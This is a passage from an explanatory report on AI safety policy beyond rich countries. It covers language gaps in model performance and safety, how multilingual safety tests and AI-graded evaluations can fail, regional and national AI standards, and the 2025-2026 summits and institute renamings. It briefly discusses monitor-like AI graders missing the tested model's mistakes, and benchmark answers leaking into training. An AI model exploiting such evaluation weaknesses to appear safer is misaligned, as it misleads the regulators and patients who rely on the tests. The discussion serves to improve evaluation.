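The panel also compares uses of AI in health care. An AI assistant in one country's national health app, adapted to local conditions, reached 93% accuracy in triaging patients, while a comparable foreign system reached 85%. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that gave clinical support with translation into and out of Kinyarwanda. Later studies in Kenya found that similar support improved patients' outcomes, but the Kenyan tool worked in English, so those studies don't show whether translated support has the same effect. The panel concludes that systems aren't ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the languages and cultures concerned.

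The panel returned to the subject in November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit, in a brief on capacity-building. According to UNIN's summary, there are substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, so a system that does well in English may not serve everyone equally. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at Bridgetown, saying that models perform far worse and can be less safe in languages ranging "from African languages to Caribbean creoles" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). This is a reasonable expectation for the creoles, but none of the evaluations above included one, so Barbados, the summit's host, would have had to run its own test to find out how a model handles Bajan.

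The brief recommends that countries do so, with evaluation sets that native speakers help to develop, so that a government can see how a system performs in its own languages and conditions. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel also wants governments to test systems in local dialects before using them in public services. Rich countries are often no more careful. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body that oversees AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

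The brief describes data and the rules for managing it as the investment that countries can reuse most and that currently attracts the least money, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). For example, a set of medical sentences that Tigrinya-speaking doctors have checked can test different models from year to year and help train another, though a model's score will mean little if it was trained on the same sentences. The panel thinks a country can adapt an existing open model at modest cost, with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

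### Is the gap closing?

The panel's July report says that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". It cites a survey of research on social bias in multilingual models, a list of twelve research questions about AI for the Global South, and a survey of gender bias in language and image systems. These are weak support for a claim about how performance has changed over time, because showing a trend requires repeating the same test on successive models.

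OpenAI hired professional translators to put MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, into 14 languages, and has published its models' scores. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered about 85% correctly in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. GPT-5, from August 2025, answered about 91% correctly in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, which narrowed the gap from 23 percentage points to 10. GPT-5's score in Swahili was only about three points below its score in Spanish.

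By this measure the gap narrowed quickly, in little more than a year. Error rates also fell substantially in both languages, but most of Yoruba speakers' relative disadvantage remained. GPT-4o got about two and a half times as many questions wrong in Yoruba (38%) as in Spanish (15%), and GPT-5 still got about twice as many wrong (19% and 9%).

Translation has improved too. Merx and colleagues found that general-purpose language models consistently beat older dedicated translation systems on their health texts. On the low-resource languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost five points higher than a leading open translation model, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a professional's. The Tigrinya errors in the panel's report might therefore be less common in a newer system, although this kind of score gives little weight to a single wrong word, even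 a serious error such as "insecticide".

There is not yet reason for the same optimism about safety. OpenAI's questions are multiple choice, so they test what a model knows without requiring it to write in Yoruba. The panel reports that in mental health, the gap between what AI can do in English and in other languages is growing, though its source dates from 2024. The caste test shows that a more capable model can also be less careful. Models released since GPT-5 probably know more in Yoruba, but a separate, repeated test is needed to find out whether they refuse the right requests in Yoruba.

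A model that barely understands a language is of little use to a criminal who speaks it, because its answers will be vague or wrong. As the model improves, it becomes more useful to the criminal. Developers who improve a model's Hausa or Khmer without extending its safety training to those languages could therefore leave people less safe than before.

### A small difference across a large health service

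Suppose a health ministry offers patients a chatbot, and 2 million people each ask it five questions a year, for a total of 10 million answers. Suppose also that one in 10,000 answers is dangerous in English, and five in 10,000 are dangerous in the main local language. The difference between these invented rates is 0.04 percentage points, which would look trivial in a report.

The service would give about 1,000 dangerous answers a year if everyone used English, and about 5,000 if everyone used the local language. A patient's chance of getting at least one during the year would rise from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. Nurses, pharmacists and patients would catch many of the mistakes. Even if only one in 20 dangerous answers led to an injury, there would be 250 injuries a year instead of 50.

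If the ministry tested the chatbot first, with 500 questions in each language, the chance of finding no dangerous answers would be about 95% in English and 78% in the local language. The ministry would most likely see two perfect scores and conclude that the chatbot was equally safe in both.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, a ministry would need to grade about 30,000 answers in each language. At two minutes an answer, grading both languages would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person. A ministry could afford this, but few published evaluations in low-resource languages are nearly that large. It could save much of the effort by focusing on questions where errors are likely and serious, such as those about the names and doses of medicines, and by checking a sample of real conversations after launch.

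The percentages in published studies can't simply replace the invented rates. The 19.1% rate of unsafe answers in *All Languages Matter* came from prompts designed to provoke them, and most patients don't write such prompts. Nigatu and colleagues' figure of over 17% was a share of the mistranslations, not of all sentences. Multiplying either percentage by the number of patients would give an alarming but meaningless total.

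### How a multilingual test can go wrong

The cheapest way to test a model in a new language is to run an English test through a translation system. The result may reflect the quality of the translation more than the safety of the model. A threat that depends on slang can be translated as a polite remark, and the model will pass by answering politely. If the translated question makes no sense, the model may give an irrelevant reply, which a grader looking only for harmful content will mark as safe. The institutes in the network's joint exercise concluded that testers need translations adapted to the local culture. Even a perfect translation of an American test will omit local issues that the original doesn't cover, such as caste.

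Writing questions locally solves that problem, but local people disagree with each other. Suppose four of five graders in Nairobi find a joke about an ethnic group harmless, and the fifth, who is the only member of that group, objects. A majority vote would discard the opinion of the person best placed to judge. A test could instead report how many graders objected and which communities they came from, but that makes it harder to produce the single score that companies and ministers like. Clearer instructions reduce disagreement caused by confusion, but they do not remove disagreement about what is offensive, and perhaps they shouldn't.

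Medical answers are easier to grade consistently. Two graders might disagree about whether an error is serious or moderate, but they would agree that calling an antibiotic an insecticide is an error. A government with a small budget would get its most dependable results by testing for factual errors first.

Many testers now use one AI model to grade another, since human graders are slow and expensive. This works least well in the languages where it would save the most money. A model that is weak in Telugu will grade Telugu answers poorly, and if it shares the weaknesses of the model being tested, it may miss the mistakes the test is meant to catch. In the network's exercise, AI and human graders agreed more in some cases than in others. A sensible compromise is to have people grade a sample in every language and to use the AI grader only where its grades match theirs.

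Governments can also misuse local testing. A ministry that decides what counts as unsafe in its own language might include criticism of the president and call this respect for local norms. Segun and colleagues recall that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to it. A national safety test would suppress such speech less visibly, because a company that wanted to pass would train its model to avoid the subject, leaving no deleted posts for users to notice.

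A model may favour a government even without any such test. The UN panel cites a study across 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. This is probably because the models learned from text those governments had shaped. A local grader who works for the state might see nothing wrong with the answers, and a foreign grader might not know enough to object.

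Outside researchers could spot political questions more easily if ministries published their tests and their instructions to graders. But models may then learn the answers during training and score well without being any safer. A ministry could publish its definitions of harm and a sample of its questions, keep the rest private, and let a university or medical association that is independent of the government inspect all the questions.

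## Regional and national definitions of safe AI

A health ministry can apply its own definition of harm when it buys software for its hospitals. It needs a law or a standard that others can follow before it can bind private companies or have another country accept its test results. Since 2023, regional bodies and several large developing countries have set out what they think safe AI requires. Most have produced strategies and guides, which are non-binding and less precise than standards.

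### Who writes international standards

A safety standard is a published document that specifies what a product or organisation must do to count as safe, or how to test it. A standard for kettles might set a maximum temperature for the handle. Standards are voluntary by default, but laws, contracts and large customers often make them compulsory.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for a system and how to assess its effects on people. Auditors can certify a company that follows it, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that a particular system works. A translation company could follow every procedure and still release a system that mistranslates "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, if nobody there had thought to test that language.

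ISO and the IEC, two international federations of national standards bodies, wrote the standard through a joint committee on AI. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and at least five countries must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a draft, national bodies send comments, usually with proposed wording, and the experts revise the text. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process often takes about three years.

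Each country has one vote at ISO and the IEC, so Kenya formally has as much say as the United States. But experts settle most of a standard's content before the final vote, and neither organization pays them. A large AI company can make standards work part of several employees' jobs, while a small country's standards office may work mostly on products such as cement and bottled water and have one person for all digital technology.

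If each trip costs $4,000 and the committee meets twice a year, following one standard for three years would cost $24,000 in travel alone, and the committee has dozens of projects. Online meetings save the fare but still take up working time. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) describes the same difficulty in international talks on AI. Most of these talks take place in expensive cities in developed countries, and many of the African experts at the centre of the discussions have moved abroad.

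A country that stays out of international standard-setting can face legal consequences later, because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Developing countries may depart from standards that do not suit their development, financial or trade needs. These rules cover goods, however, and it is uncertain how far they apply to AI services sold over the internet.

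### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. Few companies want to lose the EU's market of about 450 million fairly rich consumers. If making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, they sell the European version everywhere, and people in other countries get its protections without their governments doing anything. Foreign legislators who copy the rules sometimes have the support of companies that already comply and want their competitors to do the same.

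*Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) summarises Bradford's wider account of three centres of digital power, in which American influence comes from private companies, Chinese influence from state direction and industry, and European influence from regulation. Spiniello objects that this account presents all other countries mainly as recipients of someone else's rules or equipment.

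The effect of EU AI rules abroad depends heavily on whether companies make one version for all markets. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company will probably train one for all its markets, so European requirements for testing that model or documenting its training can also benefit users in Kenya. But a company can easily vary the service it builds around the model, for instance by offering Europeans an explanation or an appeal that Kenyans do not get. A Kenyan lender with no European customers has no commercial reason to follow EU rules. Trade is therefore likely to spread rules about model risk much better than rules about deployment risk, which will reach most countries only if their own legislators adopt them.

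Many legislators are regulating AI by level of risk. The EU's AI Act bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u report that AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia follow the same approach. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner. Okolo and Raji describe similar bills in Latin America. Brazil's has two levels of risk, "excessive" and "high", Mexico's has three, and Chile's has four.

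Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI laws but doubt that laws modelled on European texts will work. African countries also modelled their first data protection laws on European texts, and many then failed to set up a regulator or fund it adequately. They suggest that a poor fit with local conditions may be one reason for the weak enforcement. That is plausible, but an underfunded regulator would also struggle to enforce a law drafted locally.

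A country that copies the AI Act also copies its broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act leaves European standards bodies to turn into detailed technical requirements. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that companies following it comply with the requirements it covers. Only European countries' standards bodies can vote on these standards, whereas Kenya has a vote at ISO, even if it cannot afford to send an expert.

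### The African Union's two lists

The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024. It sorts the risks of AI by the kind of harm:

- **Environmental risks** include carbon emissions, electronic waste and data centres' use of scarce fresh water.
- **System-level risks** are bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
- **Structural risks** include lost jobs, wider gaps between men and women, and unequal access to AI.
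- **Risks to African values** include disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence over African countries, and the misuse of Indigenous knowledge.

This is close to the broad meaning of AI safety, with additions from the continent's history. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category with the damage from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, caused largely by companies from rich countries.

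The strategy's section on "AI safety and security" starts with a much narrower idea, keeping intruders out of AI systems and preventing data breaches. It then lists threats such as cyberattacks, fraud, images of child abuse, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and failures in critical infrastructure. For these threats, it cites a paper that the British government published for the Bletchley summit. African officials had written down their own priorities, but on safety they relied on the British government, which had chosen the first summit's subject.

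The African Union's strategy recommends several measures that would help with deployment risk. Governments would keep public registers of the AI systems in use, listing the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to make a complaint. They would also set rules for the AI that public bodies buy. The strategy calls full implementation of existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, a "crucial first step". This partly answers Yilma and Mutung'u's worry about passing new laws while the old ones go unenforced.

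None of this is binding, and implementation depends on each member state. The OECD's AI policy database entry on the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives an implementation period of 2025 to 2030. According to Spiniello, the strategy could also help African governments agree on a position before the final stages of an international negotiation, when little can still be changed.

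### What the 26.8% figure measures

The August 2025 white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun and colleagues, reported that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity" on safety, accuracy or reliability. They took this often-quoted figure from the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, whose researchers looked for evidence in 138 countries between November 2021 and November 2023 and found relevant activity in 11 of the 41 African countries covered.

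The researchers counted a country if they found a government policy, a government action or work by a non-state group, so one university project could be enough even if the government had done nothing. The standard for "concrete" policy evidence was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and its policy evidence was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure that systems were safe.

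In other ways, the figure may understate what African countries have done. The researchers may have missed activity that nobody had published online. They also stopped collecting data in the month of the Bletchley summit, before the African Union adopted its strategy and before South Africa published a draft policy framework with a section on safety. The figure reasonably describes how little was visible in 2023, but it should not be used to describe the situation in 2026.

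The white paper's list of risks has aged better. It differs from the first *International AI Safety Report* in what it puts under their three shared headings:

| Heading | Risks in the white paper |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Repression and election interference; manipulation of opinion; foreign influence; military use and loss of control; cybercrime; abuse of women and girls |
| Malfunction | Unreliable systems; bias |
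| Systemic risks | Lost jobs; environmental damage |

Many of the examples are specific to Africa. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. A power cut can interrupt a diagnostic system. Foreign influence has its own heading partly because of allegations, which China denies, that Chinese hackers took footage from cameras in the African Union's headquarters.

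The list has no heading for biological or chemical weapons, which are a priority for the British institute. An African institute that tested only for the listed risks would have a gap of its own, since an engineered pathogen released elsewhere would also reach Africa.

### Southeast Asia's guide for companies

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, wrote its guide mainly for businesses. It asks them to judge how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be (ASEAN, 2024). A system that scores low on both counts as minimal risk and can run with little human involvement. A medium-risk system needs a person to control or at least supervise it. For a high-risk system, people should keep tight control and generally make the final decision themselves.

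The guide's seven principles are much like the OECD's, but its practical material is more distinctive. It includes a template for assessing risk and examples from real organisations. In one, Singapore's government lets its staff experiment freely with language models inside a development team. They need approval from a central group before outsiders try the product and again before its full release, a process that a small company could quickly copy.

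The guide also tells companies to consider local norms, since a subject that is harmless in one ASEAN country may be unacceptable in another. It does not list those norms or explain what to do when a norm conflicts with a person's rights.

ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, welcomed the guide as groundwork for regional discussion but warned that the cost of the checks would fall disproportionately on small firms and that skilled staff might be hard to find. The guide acknowledges that a dedicated ethics board may be too much for a small company.

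ASEAN has since added a supplement on generative AI to its guide. The policy areas in the supplement (ASEAN, 2025) include security, the labelling of AI-generated content, and research on safety and alignment (making systems behave as people intend). ASEAN (2025) also published a roadmap for responsible AI that runs to 2030. The original guide was still voluntary in January 2026, according to the law firm network One Asia Lawyers (2026).

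### Latin America and UNESCO's principles

About a week before Bletchley, ministers and officials representing 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Chile and agreed on the Santiago Declaration. Two countries from the region were represented at Bletchley. The declaration adopts all ten principles in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. It treats AI as a matter of human rights, stresses inequality, democracy and Indigenous knowledge, and sets no risk levels.

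The Santiago meeting also set up a working group, led by Chile, which proposed a permanent intergovernmental council on AI for the region. A second meeting, in Montevideo in October 2024, again covered regional cooperation and policies in line with UNESCO's text.

UNESCO has two tools for putting its principles into practice. One helps a government assess whether it is ready to manage AI, and the other helps a project team work through a system's possible effects. Both could be useful to a ministry with little experience. Latin American governments have jointly agreed on UNESCO's principles, but the region's proposed binding rules are in national bills, several of which sort risks into levels much as the EU does.

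### China and India

China's main text on AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version covers risks within the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects such as lost jobs. These risks include loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help develop weapons. Chinese and British officials therefore share many stated concerns. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, like the Spanish *seguridad*.

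The framework is advisory, but China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values". In 2024 the same standards committee explained how to test for this and other risks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The committee added the second set to catch models that avoid a sensitive subject altogether. A national standard replaced this document in 2025.

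The 31 risks include discrimination and unreliable medical answers, but also inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image, which makes political censorship part of a safety score. Of all the texts here, this one is the closest to a working localised safety standard, with exact numbers that a company can check.

India's government chose a lighter approach in its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. It decided against a separate AI law for now and planned to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines call for a risk assessment framework specific to India, based on evidence of actual harm, and for a national database of AI incidents.

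Basing rules on evidence of actual harm is sensible because it keeps regulators from copying a list of worries from abroad. But the database will contain only what people report, and a bank customer who does not know that software rejected their application will not report it.

### One credit score under three texts

Suppose a lender uses AI to score applicants from their phone and mobile money records. Market traders with no payslips can now apply, but the system makes more mistakes about them than about people with salaries.

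| Text | Classification | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High risk | The legislators, in advance | Legal duties for the supplier and the lender |
| African Union strategy | System-level risk, and partly structural | Each member state | None until a national law applies |
| ASEAN guide | Probably medium or high | The lender | Voluntary human supervision or control |

The EU's rules are the clearest, because the AI Act classifies systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The supplier must check its training data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender must assess the likely effects on people's rights, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the score played in the decision. However, the supplier generally certifies its own compliance. These duties were due to start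 in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Under the African Union's strategy, the traders' problem is mainly bias, a system-level risk. It is also a structural risk, because the system could deepen existing inequality. These categories describe the harm well but create no duties. If a government followed the recommendations, the system would appear in a public register and the traders would know where to complain.

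Under the ASEAN guide, a lender's estimate of the probability of harm depends heavily on whether it counts all applicants together or each group separately. Suppose 90,000 salaried workers and 10,000 market traders apply each year, and the system wrongly rejects 2% of the salaried applicants (1,800 people) and 10% of the traders (1,000 people). The lender could honestly call the overall rate of 2.8% a low probability of harm, even though the system wrongly rejects one in ten traders.

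ASEAN names credit scoring as a use that can make discrimination worse, but doesn't give it a risk level. It encourages companies to consider the effect on vulnerable groups and whether people can challenge a decision. A careful lender would therefore choose a higher risk level in a country where traders have no means of appeal. This is an advantage over the EU's fixed list, since the same software can be more dangerous in one place than in another. The disadvantage is that the lender assesses its own system. Even if it decides that a loan officer should approve each decision, the officer may do so without checking, which the guide also warns about.

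Segun and colleagues are stricter than any of the three texts. They cite a warning that credit scoring can entrench exclusion if it ignores the informal economy. They conclude that deploying such systems is inadvisable even with local data, because AI is bad at predicting social outcomes. That conclusion seems too sweeping. Without the score, a lender might reject every trader who has no payslip, and loan officers have prejudices too. It would be better to compare the system's mistakes with those of the method it replaces.

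No text in the table sets a maximum difference between the error rates for traders and for salaried applicants, but a localised safety standard could.

### The case for local standards

The credit score shows why a country might want its own standard. European legislators had no particular reason to think about mobile money records or market traders, and a test designed in Frankfurt would probably include few of either. Tests in English have also failed to detect some of the ways models fail in other languages.

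A local standard can also be shorter. For example, a one-page rule could require lenders to give every rejected borrower a reason in their own language and the name of a person who can reconsider the decision. A consumer protection office could check compliance by phoning some rejected applicants. Checking a supplier's technical documentation, as European law requires, takes engineers that office may not have.

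Writing and applying a standard also builds skills. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini's new centre is meant to strengthen consumer protection and make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. In a country of just over a million people, the centre can hardly test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it could learn to check a lender's records. Staff who have done that will be more useful on an ISO committee than staff who have only read other countries' drafts.

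### The case against

Separate national standards raise developers' costs. If a full set of tests costs $200,000 and 15 countries each demand their own, a developer has to spend $3 million before it can sell in all of them. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up in Accra probably could not, so rules meant to protect Africans from foreign technology might leave it as their only option.

Companies may also withhold a model from a country rather than comply with its rules. In July 2024, Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. If Meta was willing to leave out a market as large as the EU, it is very unlikely to change a model for a country as small as Eswatini. Regulators do sometimes get companies to make changes. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's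 data protection authority objected to it, and restored it about a month later with more privacy information and an age check. But Italy had more leverage than a small country would, because it has nearly 60 million people and was enforcing EU law, which other European regulators could have enforced too.

A Kenyan developer that wants customers in Germany has to meet European rules whatever Kenyan law requires. If Kenyan law resembles the AI Act, much of the work of complying with one will also count toward the other. This is a better reason to copy European law than wanting to look modern, which Yilma and Mutung'u suspect is part of the motive.

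Weak enforcement, the most common objection to local standards, is at least as much a problem for imported ones. A government can partly address it through its own purchases. Even without a large regulator, it can refuse to pay for a hospital chatbot that nobody has tested in the patients' language. Purchasing decisions do not, however, protect the customers of private companies such as lenders.

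The objection about censorship is harder to answer, because the Chinese rules show that a censorship requirement can be precise and workable. Several of the other texts contain phrases that officials could misuse. The African Union lists threats to "societal cohesion", by which it means disinformation and hate speech, and ASEAN asks companies to respect local norms. Neither text calls for political censorship, but Uganda's police, for instance, might interpret threats to cohesion differently from the African Union.

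An international standard would not prevent censorship, because governments can censor without one. It would only remove the excuse that safety requires it. It is more useful to distinguish between local rules that protect people from AI systems and those that protect the government from the public. A limit on wrongful loan refusals clearly protects people, while a ban on criticising the president clearly protects the government. Rules against hate speech can do either, depending on who enforces them.

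### A common core with local additions

Countries can share an international standard for AI safety and still set some requirements of their own, as they already do for electrical goods. Under an IEC scheme with more than 50 member countries, a laboratory tests a kettle once against the international standard. It can also test for differences that particular countries have declared, such as voltage or plug shape. Certification bodies in the other member countries accept the results without repeating the tests.

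For AI, the common core could include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against attackers, and a record of how the developer trained and tested the system. Each country would add requirements that depend on its own languages, laws and institutions. For the credit score, the core might require the supplier to report error rates for different groups of applicants. Kenya would then name market traders as one of the groups, set the largest gap in error rates it will tolerate, and choose which office hears appeals.

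This would reduce duplicated costs. If the core tests cost $150,000 and each country's additions cost $20,000, testing a system for sale in 15 countries would cost $450,000 instead of $3 million. A start-up that sells in only one country would pay $170,000 and save very little, so low-risk systems would need a much lighter set of core tests.

AI is harder to certify than a kettle because a developer can update a model overnight, after it has been tested. A new version may improve in English but lose a safeguard in Kiswahili. A certificate would have to name the version tested and expire after any major change. The lender would also need to keep checking real decisions.

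International standards practice offers some protection against misuse. When a national body adopts an ISO standard with changes, it is supposed to list and explain them. If every country had to do the same for AI, a ban on political criticism would at least be public, and other countries could refuse to recognise that part of its standard. A government could ignore their refusal, but it would find it harder to present the ban as a technical detail.

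The arrangement would still favour rich countries if their experts wrote the core and included only model risk. Poor countries would have to pay for nearly all the work on deployment risk, even though they have the fewest people to do it. One remedy is to include some deployment duties in the core and let each country decide their content. For example, the core could require a company to test its system in every language it offers, using questions written by native speakers. The company would then have to pay for a test in Tigrinya before offering the service in that language.

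## From Paris to New Delhi: summits without "safety" in the title, 2025 to February 2026

The richest countries would have to agree on what belongs in a common core of safety requirements, and they have agreed less since early 2025. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Between the two summits, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

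### Paris widens the subject

France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host and participants from more than 100 countries. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*, the foreign ministry's introduction to the event, lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many kinds of user, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance.

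The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, has six priorities. They include narrowing the digital divide, keeping the market from becoming too concentrated, and steering AI towards good effects on jobs. The signatories saw a need for a network of observatories to study those effects. They had also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits. The statement lists human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection as subjects for further work. It covers much of what campaigners mean by AI safety in the broad sense, though mostly under other headings.

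Research ICT Africa's comparison of the summits, *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), lists a $400 million investment in Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative. That was roughly four times the value of the African programme announced at Bletchley. France and two UN agencies led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments, among them Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco.

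The Paris statement gave safety one short paragraph. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

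The subject had widened much more than the range of countries. The Canadian list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and 33 of the 58 countries are European. Seven are African and four are Latin American, which are almost the same shares as at Bletchley. No Caribbean or Pacific island state signed. (Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a slightly higher total of 61 countries.)

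### Two refusals

Britain and the United States had both signed at Bletchley, and neither signed in Paris.

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity in it on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental content was probably not the obstacle to signing the statement.

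Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was not convinced, saying it was hard to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

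The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette noted. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance was clearer about the general direction, telling the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He was there to talk about "AI opportunity", Shivaram (2025) reported for American public radio in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*.

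Vance also warned other countries against taking up cheap offers like that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a month earlier had released a capable model that anyone could use for free. Doing so, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. Depending on a foreign supplier is a real risk, but it applies to American suppliers too, as Washington showed in June 2026 when its order cut foreign users off from one of Anthropic's models.

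The British government thought the statement too weak on one kind of danger, while the American government apparently thought it said too much about risk and inclusion. At the same summit, French president Emmanuel Macron defended regulation, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen stressed innovation and open-source technology. The governments that had agreed on a testing plan at Bletchley now described the purpose of the summits differently.

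### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The venue fitted the objection Britain had just made in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and an early task for the new criminal misuse team, preventing the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

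The institute's tests seem to have changed less than its name. Loss of control stayed on the agenda. In the letter to Parliament explaining the new name, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

The announcement ruled out a wider remit. After February 2025, foreign governments no longer had much reason to hope that the institute would publish tests for bias that they could reuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence for a different reason, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and can endanger the national security they are supposed to serve. The British announcement also included an agreement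 with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made the government a partner, and perhaps a future customer, of a company whose models its institute tests.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour.

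Besides testing, the centre's duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Kenya, which belongs to the same network of safety institutes, was drafting an AI law. If Washington judges such a law burdensome, the centre has instructions to resist it.

This also affects how other governments should read the centre's results. It concluded that DeepSeek's model did worse in several areas, including accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). That may well be right, but a ministry choosing between a Chinese and an American model would want a second opinion from a tester whose job did not include promoting one country's industry.

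The centre kept testing American models. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a change in the White House's position. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models widely. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) linked the order to the models' growing skill at cyberattacks.

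In September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about sixteen months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

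Kyle and Lutnick each changed an institute's purpose with an announcement, without needing another country's consent. UN members, by contrast, spent almost a year negotiating the terms of a scientific panel that cannot make recommendations. Neither man could make anyone else adopt the new wording, and the General Assembly still uses "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the two governments control what their own testers look for and whether the results are published. A foreign regulator that had relied on American reports now has no new ones to read and no vote on the matter.

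### Who signed in New Delhi

India's summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the Global South. It was also far more open than the first summit, at Bletchley, which about 150 people attended. An estimated 50,000 came to the main venue in New Delhi, many of them hoping to find jobs or funding, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). Queues and traffic made some speakers miss their own panels, and delegates said the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels.

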